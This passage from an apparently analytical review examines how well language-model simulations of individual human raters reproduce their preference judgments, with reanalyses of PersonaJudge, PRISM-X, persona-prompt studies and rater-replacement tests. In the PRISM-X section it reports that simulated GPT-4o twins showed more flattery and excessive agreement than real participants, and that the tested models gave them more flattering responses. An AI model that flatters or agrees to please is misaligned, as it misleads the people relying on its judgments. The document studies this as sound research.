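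On harmlessness, this advantage appeared only with two or more examples, as we would expect if the model were gradually learning about the person. On helpfulness, it was four points with a single example and barely grew after that. Part of that advantage may come from a special rule for two raters who rarely chose neutral. Their simulations skipped the first step, which gave the method information about them that wasn't in the examples.

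The next table compares the simulation with simpler predictions on the pairs where at least two of the three raters agreed.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Most common answer in the whole task | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| The rater's own most frequent answer | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| Simulation, average of all combinations | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| Majority answer for that pair | 79.8% | 76.7% |

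On average, the simulation did not reliably do better than always guessing the rater's most frequent answer. Across all pairs, it was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The best combination scored higher than the average, but the significance test covers only the average.

The design of the prompt may be part of the problem. In the first step, He and colleagues balanced the examples so that half were neutral, regardless of how often the rater chose neutral. The examples therefore don't show whether the rater chooses neutral 10% or 80% of the time, which is the information that the most-frequent-answer rule uses. Adding a line to the prompt with the rater's actual rates would take almost no extra work.

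The majority answer's accuracy is inflated because the rater's own vote counts toward it. If we exclude that vote, the figures imply that when the other two raters agreed, the third gave the same answer about 66% of the time on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness. So if two people have already agreed on an item, using their answer to fill in a third person's would probably be more accurate than this simulation.

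### Judgments that depart from the consensus

In this data, raters departed from the majority answer in 20.2% of harmlessness judgments and 23.3% of helpfulness judgments. The simulation correctly predicted 36.7% and 36.0% of these dissenting judgments, respectively, whereas copying the majority answer would get all of them wrong.

He and colleagues argue that this accuracy must come from information about the individual, because a method that always predicts the consensus would score zero. But the simulation did only about three percentage points better than a random choice among three answers, which would be right 33% of the time.

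Two other measures look more encouraging. The simulation disagreed with the consensus more often when the rater did, by 12 points on harmlessness and 15 on helpfulness. When both disagreed with the consensus, the simulation picked the rater's answer 62–63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But neither result requires knowledge of the rater. People tend to split on pairs that are hard to judge, and any judge will disagree with the majority more often on those. Applying the same measures to the models without examples would show how much of the effect depends on knowledge of the rater.

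The published figures also let us work out how the simulation did when the rater agreed with the majority.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the rater agreed with the majority | 52% | 58% |
| Accuracy when the rater dissented | 37% | 36% |
| How often real raters dissented | 20% | 23% |
| How often simulated raters dissented | 50% | 46% |
| Simulated dissents that matched a real one | 15% | 18% |

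The simulated raters dissent at least twice as often as the real ones, so the simulation doesn't replace minority views with the consensus. But most of this dissent doesn't match that of the person being simulated. In many of the errors, the real rater was neutral and the simulation chose A or B. A developer who checked only whether the simulated raters disagreed with one another would miss how little of that disagreement reflects the real raters' views.

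Raters who diverged more from the others were harder to simulate. The correlation between divergence and simulation accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. Raters who often chose neutral were also harder to simulate, especially on helpfulness. The link with divergence remained after the researchers controlled for neutral ratings, but it was no longer statistically significant on helpfulness.

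Part of that link is arithmetic. If the simulation handled everyone equally well, with the accuracies in the table, its accuracy on harmlessness would be about 51% for a rater who dissented on 10% of pairs and about 46% for one who dissented on 40%. Overall accuracy is higher for conventional raters because more of their judgments are of the kind the simulation gets right. We need a simulation least for those judgments, since other people's answers are a good substitute. They are a poor substitute for the answers of someone like Elif, whose dissents the simulation predicts not much better than a guess would.

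### People's own consistency as a ceiling

He and colleagues did not ask their raters to judge the same pairs twice, so we don't know the highest accuracy achievable on this test. An accuracy of 58% would be impressive if people agreed with their own earlier judgments only 60% of the time, but poor if they agreed 95% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair used stored personal information about them. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first rated one response much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better.

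Researchers often treat such a figure as a ceiling, but a good simulation can exceed it. Suppose someone chooses A with probability p each time a certain pair comes up. Two independent answers agree with this probability:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If p, the probability that a person chooses A, is 0.8, the person agrees with their earlier self 68% of the time, and a simulation that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. Agreement could also be 68% if people always repeated themselves on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, but then no simulation could do better than 68%. So for choices between two options, retest agreement of 68% means the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%.

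In the same study, a language model given each participant's stored information predicted 59.6% of the clear preferences, close to the score from always guessing the more common answer. A small model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. It weighted qualities such as whether a response made unwarranted personal assumptions, and it used the same weights for everyone.

Some studies divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes how Park and colleagues did this for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. A score of 1 means that the simulation matched a person's answers as well as the person did when asked again two weeks later. Simulations based on an interview and survey answers scored 0.86, but those that used only demographic details scored 0.74, so most of the 0.86 required very little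 knowledge of the individual.

Matching the average answer is even weaker evidence that a simulation captures individual people. On one questionnaire scale in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people averaged 3.579 and their simulations 3.573, but the simulations varied less from person to person. Shrinkage reduces variation in the same way.

Some judgments may also have no stable preference behind them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people will rate a routine greeting if asked, even if they have no opinion about it. When the team removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Simulating a person is only meaningful on items where that person would give roughly the same answer again.

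### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to the people in PRISM, two years after they had rated responses for that dataset. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries. Each of them talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- **Untuned:** Llama 3.1, a small open model, as its developer released it.
- **Pooled:** the same model, trained further on all PRISM participants' preferences together.
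- **Personal:** the same model, trained on those preferences along with a set of learned numbers for each participant, which it reads before the prompt. As in LoRe, each participant's numbers are a weighted combination of components that everyone shares.
- **Prompted:** an untuned Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

The experiment had four rounds, on a free topic, the participant's values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote one opening message and picked the best of the four responses. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for each.

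| Model | Picked after first response | Rating compared with untuned | Weekly price compared with untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | — | — |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on everyone's preferences produced about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference of 1.46 points was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people ranked each of the two models first was not. This agrees with the earlier tests on PRISM, in which per-rater terms added little or nothing.

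Even the small remaining gain may not come from knowledge of the individual. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for longer responses, the personal model kept a clear advantage over the untuned model, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. They interpret this as a sign that fitting the individual helps in ways beyond length. But the personal and pooled models also differed in how they were trained, and no participant talked with a personal model fitted to someone else, so we can't tell whether the participant's own numbers mattered.

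The two-year gap probably doesn't explain the small gain. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences.

### The GPT-4o twins

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a simulated "twin" of each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, description of their values and statement of how an AI should behave. Unlike in PersonaJudge, the prompt contained none of the person's past judgments.

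In the easier version, the twin read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the harder one, the twin received only the general topic, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them.

As a benchmark, the researchers used the participants' own consistency within a round. They turned each person's four ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly. This measures agreement between two ways of asking in one sitting, so it may be higher than agreement after several weeks. The last column below shows their measure, Kendall's tau, converted into the share of model pairs in the right order.

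| Prediction of the participant's ranking | Favorite model correct | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 50% |
| Twin, after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| Twin, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

On the easier version, the twins score about a third of the way from chance to the participants' own consistency, and on the harder version about a sixth. The personal model's popularity alone could explain the harder version's score. The human rankings imply that this model came first in roughly a third of rounds, so predicting it every time would identify the favorite about as often as the twins did.

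Despite this, the twins' combined rankings looked very similar to the human ones. The four models' estimated popularity correlated with the human result at 0.99 in the easier version and 0.98 in the harder one. Such correlations are not hard to reach with only four models, two of which people clearly preferred to the others. The harder version ranked all four models correctly, but the easier one put the pooled model ahead of the personal one. This reversed the closest comparison, where a developer would most need an experiment.

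The twins came close to meeting the shares standard but failed the person standard. Randomly shuffling the twins' rankings among the participants would not change the combined ranking.

The order in which GPT-4o read the conversations caused some of the individual errors. In the harder version, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last model best in 7.2%. In the easier version, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People slightly favored the last model, ranking it best in 28.6% of rounds. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, which keeps this bias out of the combined ranking but leaves it in each individual ranking. Averaging several rankings of the same conversations in different orders should reduce it.

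The twins also chose different topics from the real participants, favoring general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real participants brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or immigration to the UK. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models avoid starting such conversations. Within each topic area, the twins' messages were much more alike than people's, especially on emotional wellbeing. If simulated raters choose the items as well as judge them, the table will have few items on the subjects that divide people most.

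In a third version, each twin started from the participant's real opening message and still identified the favorite only about 32% of the time, so choosing the wrong topics doesn't explain the poor accuracy.

The conversations then developed differently. On a scale from 1 to 10, the twins scored 3.41 for flattery and excessive agreement, while real participants scored 1.18. The four models also gave the twins more opinionated and more flattering responses. So in the harder version, the twins and the participants were judging different behavior.

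### Newer models

GPT-4o and the four models in PersonaJudge are far behind the best models of late 2026, and Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a common but basic method. Newer models may well do better, but most tests of them measure whether a simulated person writes like the real one. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6 out of 100 for how closely its simulated conversations matched real ones, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.5. A much smaller model trained to simulate users scored 94.0. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) tested whether people could tell a particular user's writing from an imitation. GPT-5 imitated users little better than a small model not trained for the task, because its writing was wordy and cautious, like an assistant's.

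There is less evidence on judgments. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), giving GPT-5 mini a full description of each person improved its predictions of how they would rate marketing material. That suggests newer models can use personal information, but it doesn't show whether they predict dissenting judgments accurately.

Better reasoning won't necessarily help. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with versions trained to reason on problems with one correct answer. On items that divided raters, the reasoning models better estimated the share of raters who chose each label in only 18% of comparisons. The test covered these shares rather than individual raters' choices, but a model trained to find a single right answer seems poorly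 suited to simulating a rater in the minority. In PersonaJudge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also had no clear advantage over the other models.

The obvious next experiment is to rerun PersonaJudge with a current model and report accuracy on dissenting judgments separately. The raters should also repeat some of their judgments, so that we know how accurate we can expect the model to be.

### Consent to being simulated

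A simulated judgment in Elif's row attributes to Elif an opinion she never gave. At the accuracies above, the attribution will often be wrong. If the items concern abortion or religion, she may also prefer to keep her opinion private. Replacing her name with an ID number gives limited protection if the same record lists age, country, occupation and religion.

The raters in PersonaJudge gave informed consent and could withdraw without penalty. He and colleagues recommend transparency, consent and human oversight for any practical use. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent for the new study and for linking its data to PRISM, and released the simulated judgments alongside the matching human ones. It is not obvious that people who agree to join a study and have their records linked have also agreed to have a model answer on their behalf.

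The PRISM-X participants rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalizing an AI. Methods based on judgments or preferences they had deliberately given averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. These questions were about getting better responses for oneself, and people may object more to a prediction that strangers will read as their opinion.

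*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), an article on simulating Holocaust survivors, raises the questions of what people need to know before they can consent to a digital duplicate and whether they can later revoke that consent. Both questions also apply to simulated raters. A consent form should at least explain that a model will predict raters' answers to items they never saw, and say who will see the predictions and whether anyone will train on them. Developers can also keep predictions in a separate table, labeled with the model that made them, and let raters inspect, correct or delete their own. Revoked consent is harder to honor once training has begun, because deleting Elif's simulated judgments does not remove their influence from a reward model already trained on them.

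## Adding simulated raters to training data

A developer who has few judgments from people over 65 can add simulated ones to the training data. The usual method is a persona prompt, which describes a kind of person, such as a retired woman with a high school education, and instructs a language model to judge as that person would. A persona based only on traits doesn't represent any specific person, whereas PersonaJudge used real people's own judgments to try to simulate each person.

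The developer has to decide whom to simulate, how many judgments to add and how to mix them with the real ones.

### Whom to simulate

Language models asked to invent raters tend to invent similar ones. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) compared invented profiles with the real participants in PRISM. Measured by entropy, the participants' birth countries were as varied as 20 equally common countries, while those in the invented profiles were only as varied as two. They also created 826 profiles from people's posts on Bluesky, a social network. A language model extracted traits and interests from up to 100 posts per person, removed contradictions and summarized the rest as a short biography. Birth countries in these profiles were as varied as about 12 equally common ones.

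The more varied profiles did not produce better preference data for PRISM. Li and colleagues had a large model predict which responses each profiled person would like, then trained five smaller models on the predictions. The table shows F1 scores for predicting PRISM participants' real choices.

| Model | Before training | Trained with invented profiles | Trained with profiles from posts |
|---|---|---|---|
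| Qwen3 8B | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.667 | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.676 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.548 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.489 | 0.664 | 0.663 |

Profiles from posts did better than invented ones for only one model, by 0.003. Both kinds of simulated data lowered the largest model's score. The two models with the lowest starting scores gained the most, perhaps because they learned how to do the task rather than anything about individual taste.

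Li and colleagues blame the format. PRISM describes its participants by categories such as age and birthplace, so the team had to reduce each biography to the same categories, which lost much of the detail. After that, 87.2% of the training pairs received the same label from both kinds of profile. The explanation is plausible, because profiles from posts did better for all five models on book recommendations, which didn't require this step. But the labels would also match if the large model based them mostly on the responses and little on the profile. Labeling the same pairs without any profile would show how much of the agreement this explains.

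Longer persona descriptions don't necessarily help either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6-sol eight policy questions from Korean national surveys. With no persona, the share choosing each position differed from the real share by an average of 41 percentage points. Giving the model a person's sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points. With a full life story added, it was 31.

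Answers to related questions are more useful. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey matched real groups best at every group size, and their advantage was largest for small groups. Personas built from a different set of surveys did worst. So simulating a rare group well probably requires real answers on similar subjects, which the developer often lacks.

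Using several language models adds variety to the simulated ratings, but the models may not differ from each other in the ways people do. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), labels from one model playing different personas agreed more than labels from different models playing the same persona.

### How accurate persona prompts are

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested persona prompts before training on them. They used DICES-350, the two POPQUORN tasks, a large collection of social media comments rated for toxicity, and a new dataset of ratings of how doctors spoke to patients with prostate cancer. Four language models each received a rater's demographic traits, wrote a short explanation from that perspective and gave a rating.

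The baseline predictor always gives the dataset's mean rating. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and real ratings. Ratings run from 1 to 5, except for safety, which is rated from 1 to 3.

| Dataset | Always the mean | Llama 3.3 70B | Best of the other three models | Llama's correlation with real ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.815 | 0.778 | 1.068 | 0.47 |
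| Politeness | 0.846 | 0.933 | 0.956 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.829 | 0.488 | 0.553 | 0.20 |
| Doctor–patient communication | 0.873 | 1.015 | 0.989 | 0.23 |
| Toxicity | 1.045 | 0.927 | 1.178 | 0.41 |

On politeness and doctor–patient communication, even the best model did worse than the mean. On offensiveness, only Llama did better than random guessing, which scored 0.954.

Llama's politeness ratings still contain useful information. They tended to rise and fall with the real ones (correlation 0.50), but their level or spread was wrong. A straight-line correction fitted to real ratings would bring the squared error 25% below that of always predicting the mean rating (0.5² = 0.25).

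The safety result is less impressive than it looks because the mean is a poor guess when most ratings are at the ends of the scale. If nearly all the ratings were 1 or 3, the mean's error of 0.829 would imply that about 29% were 3s, and always answering 1 would give an error of about 0.59. Llama's error was lower than that, but its correlation with the real ratings was only 0.20.

The prompt may have made the doctor–patient ratings worse by instructing the model to use the whole scale from 1 to 5 over many evaluations, regardless of the snippet being rated. This makes the ratings look as varied as human ones, but some of the variation is unrelated to what the doctor said.

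### How many judgments to add, and how to mix them

Xu and colleagues then added simulated ratings to the training data of their own model, DEM-MoE. This mixture-of-experts model contains several small networks, called experts. Its input combines the text with learned numbers for the rater and the rater's demographic traits. For each prediction, a gate picks the two or three most relevant experts, and the model turns their weighted outputs into a rating. Raters from similar groups can therefore share an expert. Without simulated data, DEM-MoE had the lowest error of the models tested for every demographic group on toxicity, but it did worse on safety, where demographics predicted little.

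The team compared four ways of choosing what to add:

- **Half:** one simulated rating for every two real ones.
- **Equal:** one simulated rating for every real one.
- **Fill:** enough simulated ratings to bring every item up to the number on the most-rated item.
- **Cluster:** ratings from personas chosen to represent typical and contrasting raters.

If an item has six real ratings and the most-rated item has ten, "half" adds three simulated ratings, "equal" adds six and "fill" adds four. These three methods pick personas at random from the demographic combinations in the real data, so they can add ratings from rare combinations but not from missing ones. On DICES-350, "fill" should add nothing, because every conversation already has 123 ratings.

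The cluster method groups real raters by demographics and by the average and spread of their ratings. For each item, it picks a cluster at random, then draws half the personas from raters near that cluster's center and half from distant clusters.

There were also three ways to mix the ratings:

- **Pretrain, then fine-tune:** train on simulated ratings first and real ones afterward, so that the real ratings can correct what the model learned from the simulated ones.
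- **Unweighted:** train on both together and count every error equally.
- **Weighted:** train on both together, but give each simulated rating its own weight.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The weight of a simulated rating is:

$$w = A \times \frac{1}{T} \times \frac{1}{P}$$

A is one over the simulation's average error for the persona's demographic groups. P is the prevalence of the persona's cluster, a set of raters with similar combinations of traits. Xu and colleagues call T a trustworthiness score, but they base it on the simulation's error for that cluster. The formula divides by T, which makes sense only if a larger T means a larger error. The formula therefore favors personas that the model simulates well and clusters with few real raters.

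These two aims can conflict. Suppose the simulation's error is twice as large for a rare group as for a common one, and A and T use the same error.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters (P) | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Error of the simulation (T) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| A | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 1/T | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 1/P | 2.5 | 50 |
| Weight | 3.9 | 19.5 |

Each rating from the rare group counts five times as much as one from the common group, although its error is typically twice as large. Because the rare group is 20 times smaller, its error would have to be about 4.5 (√20) times the common group's before its ratings counted for less. That would be an error of 3.6 on a scale where the largest possible error is 4, so in practice the rare group's ratings always count for more. If P is a share, as here, both kinds of simulated rating also count for more than a real one, which always has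 a weight of 1.

Averaging can make the problem worse. A persona of a Black woman over 65 gets its value of A by averaging the errors for Black raters, women and older raters, even if the model is bad at simulating people with all three traits. If A were 1.25 for the rare group too, that group's weight would double to 39.

The errors are also uncertain for rare groups. In the doctor–patient data, raters aged 85 to 99 supplied 14 ratings. Each participant saw 15 snippets, so these probably came from one person. If the simulation happened to predict that person's ratings well, the formula would give a large weight to every simulated rater of that age. A safer rule would cap the weights at 1 and drop any group for which the simulation predicts ratings less accurately than the group's real average does.

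### Where the added ratings helped

No combination helped on every dataset. On offensiveness and safety, unweighted and weighted mixing both reduced DEM-MoE's error, and these were the largest gains. On politeness, simulated ratings made little difference overall, although weighted training with the cluster personas gave the lowest error. On doctor–patient communication, simulated ratings did not help, and the cluster method did worst.

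Where the gains were largest, adding half as many or an equal number of ratings from random personas did better than the cluster method, which was supposed to add more diverse views. Xu and colleagues call this surprising. One reason may be that the published prompts describe raters only by their demographics. The cluster method might select someone because they rate unusually harshly, but a prompt that gives only age, race, gender and education leaves that out. The simulated rater is then no harsher than any other with the same demographics.

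The two datasets that gained most from simulated ratings were the two where persona prompts predicted ratings better than the mean did. This pattern fits the results better than the team's suggestion that simulated ratings help most when raters disagree a lot. Offensiveness and doctor–patient communication have the same inter-rater agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.287), but only offensiveness benefited. Four datasets are too few to settle which explanation is right, but a developer can easily compare persona prompts with the mean before adding simulated ratings.

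The gain on safety probably didn't come from new viewpoints, since all 123 raters had already judged every conversation. The extra ratings may instead have kept the model from overfitting its few hundred training conversations. The error measure also averages over demographic groups, so a lower error doesn't show that the model got better at predicting people who disagree with their own group.

Relying entirely on simulated ratings is riskier. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, had an older model, Llama 2 13B, play eight raters judging whether people had abused a chatbot. At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated raters agreed with one another much more than the real ones did, with an alpha of 0.91 compared with 0.65. Models of individual raters did worse on human labels when trained on simulated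 ones. The best model's F1 fell from 0.886 to 0.842, while the F1 of a model that read only the text fell from 0.859 to 0.831. The gain from knowing who the rater was therefore shrank from 0.027 to 0.011. Seven of the eight real raters most resembled the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia.

For ratings that draw on personal experience, such as those of doctors, Xu and colleagues advise using simulated data sparingly, labeling it clearly and never substituting it for real judgments.

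### Artificial users made from reward models

Simulated raters can also be built from reward models instead of persona prompts. In *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), the dataset on which several methods above scored around 90%, each simulated user's taste is a randomly weighted average of ten reward models' scores. The dataset contains 10,402 prompts, each with eight responses from strong language models. Each user's weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread across the ten models. With a large α, every user weights the models almost equally, so users have similar tastes. The main experiments used an α of 0.05. At that setting, two reward models picked at random in proportion to one user's weights are the same 70% of the time on average, so most users' preferences closely follow one reward model, with small contributions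 from others.

The artificial users disagree more than persona-prompted ones do. Among 1,000 artificial users, one response won more than half the votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% of prompts among 1,000 personas. Zollo and colleagues created the personas by prompting a reward model rather than a chat model, so the comparison may understate what persona prompts can do.

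The team also compared the artificial users' answers to opinion questions with those of Americans. A representativeness score of 1 means that both chose each answer in the same proportions. The artificial users scored 0.839 for the whole population, higher than every language model in an earlier study. Their scores for different groups were almost the same, such as 0.833 for Black Americans and 0.832 for White Americans. But the artificial users have no race or income, so each score compares the same set of users with a different group. The high scores therefore show that the users' answers are about as spread out as people's. They don't measure whether the users reproduce differences between groups.

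Success on PersonalLLM shows that a method can infer a user's weights from a few consistent choices. This is a useful test because a method that fails even here is unlikely to succeed with people. Success doesn't show that real tastes are mixtures of a few shared components, or that people choose as consistently as the simulated users do. VRF was far more accurate on PersonalLLM than on PRISM, whose ratings come from real people.

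Artificial users also can't prefer a response that all ten reward models score lower than the alternative, because each user's scores are a weighted average of the models' scores. A rater like Elif, who prefers what most people dislike, may have no counterpart even among a million such users. Zollo and colleagues present their users as a testbed for developing methods and don't claim that these users portray people faithfully.

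### Narrow opinions within groups

Persona prompts can represent every demographic group and still leave out most of the disagreement within each one. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three Llama models questions on abortion and unauthorized immigration from a 2020 American election survey, using personas that covered 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. In 40% of these groups, at least 95% of real respondents chose the same answer on abortion. GPT-4's simulated respondents reached that level of agreement in 80% of the groups. On immigration, the share of groups with that much agreement was 30% for real respondents and nearly 100% for GPT-4.

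The real groups are probably less uniform than these figures suggest. The survey had 6,475 respondents, or about 16 per combination, and a group with one respondent always appears unanimous.

Li, Li and Qiu offer an explanation based on accuracy. Suppose a share p of a group holds each opinion, and the model gives each opinion with probability q. The chance that the model's answer matches that of a random member is:

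$$U = \sum_i p_i q_i \leq p_{\max}$$

U is highest when the model always gives the most common opinion. For the same reason, entering A in every cell was more accurate than random draws in the earlier example. The survey results show the same pattern, with each group weighted by its share of the population.

| Method of guessing a group member's answer | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Always the group's most common answer | 56% | 59% |
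| GPT-4 with a persona prompt | 49% | 55% |
| The answer of another random member | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4 predicted group members better than real members of the same group would, even though its answers were much less varied than theirs.

The proof covers models rewarded for matching an answer. The first stage of training instead penalizes a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real next word, and this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. The explanation fits later training better, when developers reward the responses that people prefer. All four models in the study had been through this later training.

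Persona prompts can narrow the range of opinion within groups without being less accurate for rare groups than for common ones. Xu and colleagues generally found no gap in error between common and rare groups, with exceptions such as politeness raters without a high school diploma and doctor–patient raters who gave their race as "Other". As with P-GenRM's clusters, a simulation that always gives the majority view leaves out each group's dissenters, but it is equally accurate for a common and a rare group if the majority makes up the same share of both.

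The finding of no gap is also uncertain for the rarest groups. Only 86 ratings came from doctor–patient raters who hadn't finished high school, probably about six people.

Newer models have the same problem. Jang and colleagues compared personas with the same sex, age, education and region, each with its own life story. On the original survey questionnaire, two such personas chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, while two real people with the same traits did so 4–8% of the time. The average error for each group was also large, between 21 and 40 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one real group favored a position more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. A table built from these personas would fail both the person standard and the group standard.

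Making the answers more random restores variety but doesn't reproduce the judgments of minority raters, which differ from the majority's in consistent ways. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that the spread of opinion among simulated members of the same US party was 41–91% of the human level, with GPT-6.1-Sol producing the narrowest spread. Raising the randomness setting, asking for diversity or adding life stories loosened the links between a persona's opinions, mainly by making its answers noisier. With these changes, personas run on Qwen, an open model, repeated their answers only 33–59% as reliably as people did after ten days.

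Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting differences from its party. Every persona has a set of values and a level of interest in politics, and the less interested personas often lean to one side of their party on particular issues. For example, a Democrat might always be more conservative on taxes than other Democrats. On the same survey, the Qwen personas were 95% as consistent as people, and their opinions correlated with one another in a more human pattern than those of any other kind of persona made equally consistent.

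This may be the most promising way to simulate minority raters, because each dissenter keeps dissenting on the same issues. But the method chooses at random who dissents and on what, so it can add a plausible number of people like Elif without predicting what Elif thinks. Bang and colleagues tested it on political surveys and did not use the answers to train a reward model.

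## Testing whether a simulated rater can replace a human one

A model's judgment costs less than a person's, so a developer wants to know whether adding one would work about as well as asking another person. Researchers call this the replacement question. The model only has to be an acceptable extra rater, which is easier than predicting Elif's answers.

### Why agreement with the majority is a poor test

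Most studies combine the human judgments of each item into one label, usually the majority answer, and report how often the model matches it. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular of two answers on every item. A new person would then match the majority of three such raters 61% of the time, so a model that scored 61% would look poor even though it did as well as a human.

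Comparing the score with how often people agree with each other is misleading too. Two of these raters agree 58% of the time, so a model that behaved exactly like one of them would seem to beat people by three points. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out that a combined label is less noisy than one person's judgment. As a fairer baseline, they compare each person's judgment with a label that leaves it out. On three collections of software-engineering judgments, such as ratings of code summaries, the best models from the original studies scored below this baseline overall.

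Models can also seem better than people on the items that people dispute most. Part of this comes from how researchers select the items. If they pick items because three raters disagreed, those three are bound to look inconsistent, but the selection doesn't put other raters at the same disadvantage. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the model's place on disputed code summaries, the person also showed the apparent advantage that GPT-4-turbo had in judging the summaries' content.

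The majority label is especially unsuitable for checking minority views. In the 70% example, a model that always gives the more popular answer matches the majority of three raters 78% of the time, 17 points more than a real person, even though it never gives the minority answer. Choosing a model this way can also lead to a worse choice when items have several defensible ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, found that the model selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several right answers.

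### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the replacement question into a test with a yes-or-no result. For choices between fixed answers, it works like this:

1. Leave out one rater, say Ana.
2. For each item Ana judged, find the share of the other raters who match Ana and the share who match the model.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the model.
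4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because the model is cheaper. The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The model wins against Ana if its figure is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat for every rater. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In the invented example where Elif always chooses B and the other four always choose A, a model that always chooses A would tie with Ana and beat Elif on every pair, because Elif disagrees with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that gives the majority answer on every item gets the best possible score. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to raters from minority groups, or to items that a single rater flagged as hateful. Researchers then have to decide in advance whose disagreement should get more weight.

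The test compares the model with one person at a time, so the same people must each judge at least 30 of the same items. Crowdsourced datasets often don't meet this condition. A random sample of 300 pairs from MultiPref, for example, would contain only about five judgments per rater.

### AltRA-Test

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed the need for shared raters. Their team includes all three creators of the earlier test. The new one asks whether a group of raters agrees about as well after a model takes one person's place:

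1. Draw items at random from the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the dataset. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human judgments at random.
3. Make a copy of these three and replace one of them, again at random, with the model's judgment.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha across all the human panels and across all the mixed ones.
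5. Subtract the human agreement from the mixed agreement and add a margin, which is the loss the developer is willing to accept.
6. Repeat these steps several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

The test requires at least three human judgments per item, which rules out PRISM. The three people can be different for every item, because the test doesn't depend on who gave which judgment.

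For panels of three, the margin is:

$$\text{permitted loss} = c \times (1 - \text{human agreement})$$

The recommended value of c is 0.1, which lets disagreement grow by a tenth. Human agreement on MultiPref is 0.28, so disagreement is 0.72. Agreement in the mixed panels can therefore fall by up to 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, to 0.208.

This is more lenient than it looks, because two of the three people are still in the panel. Of the three pairs in a mixed panel, one consists of two humans and the other two include the model. If the model uses each label as often as people do, then:

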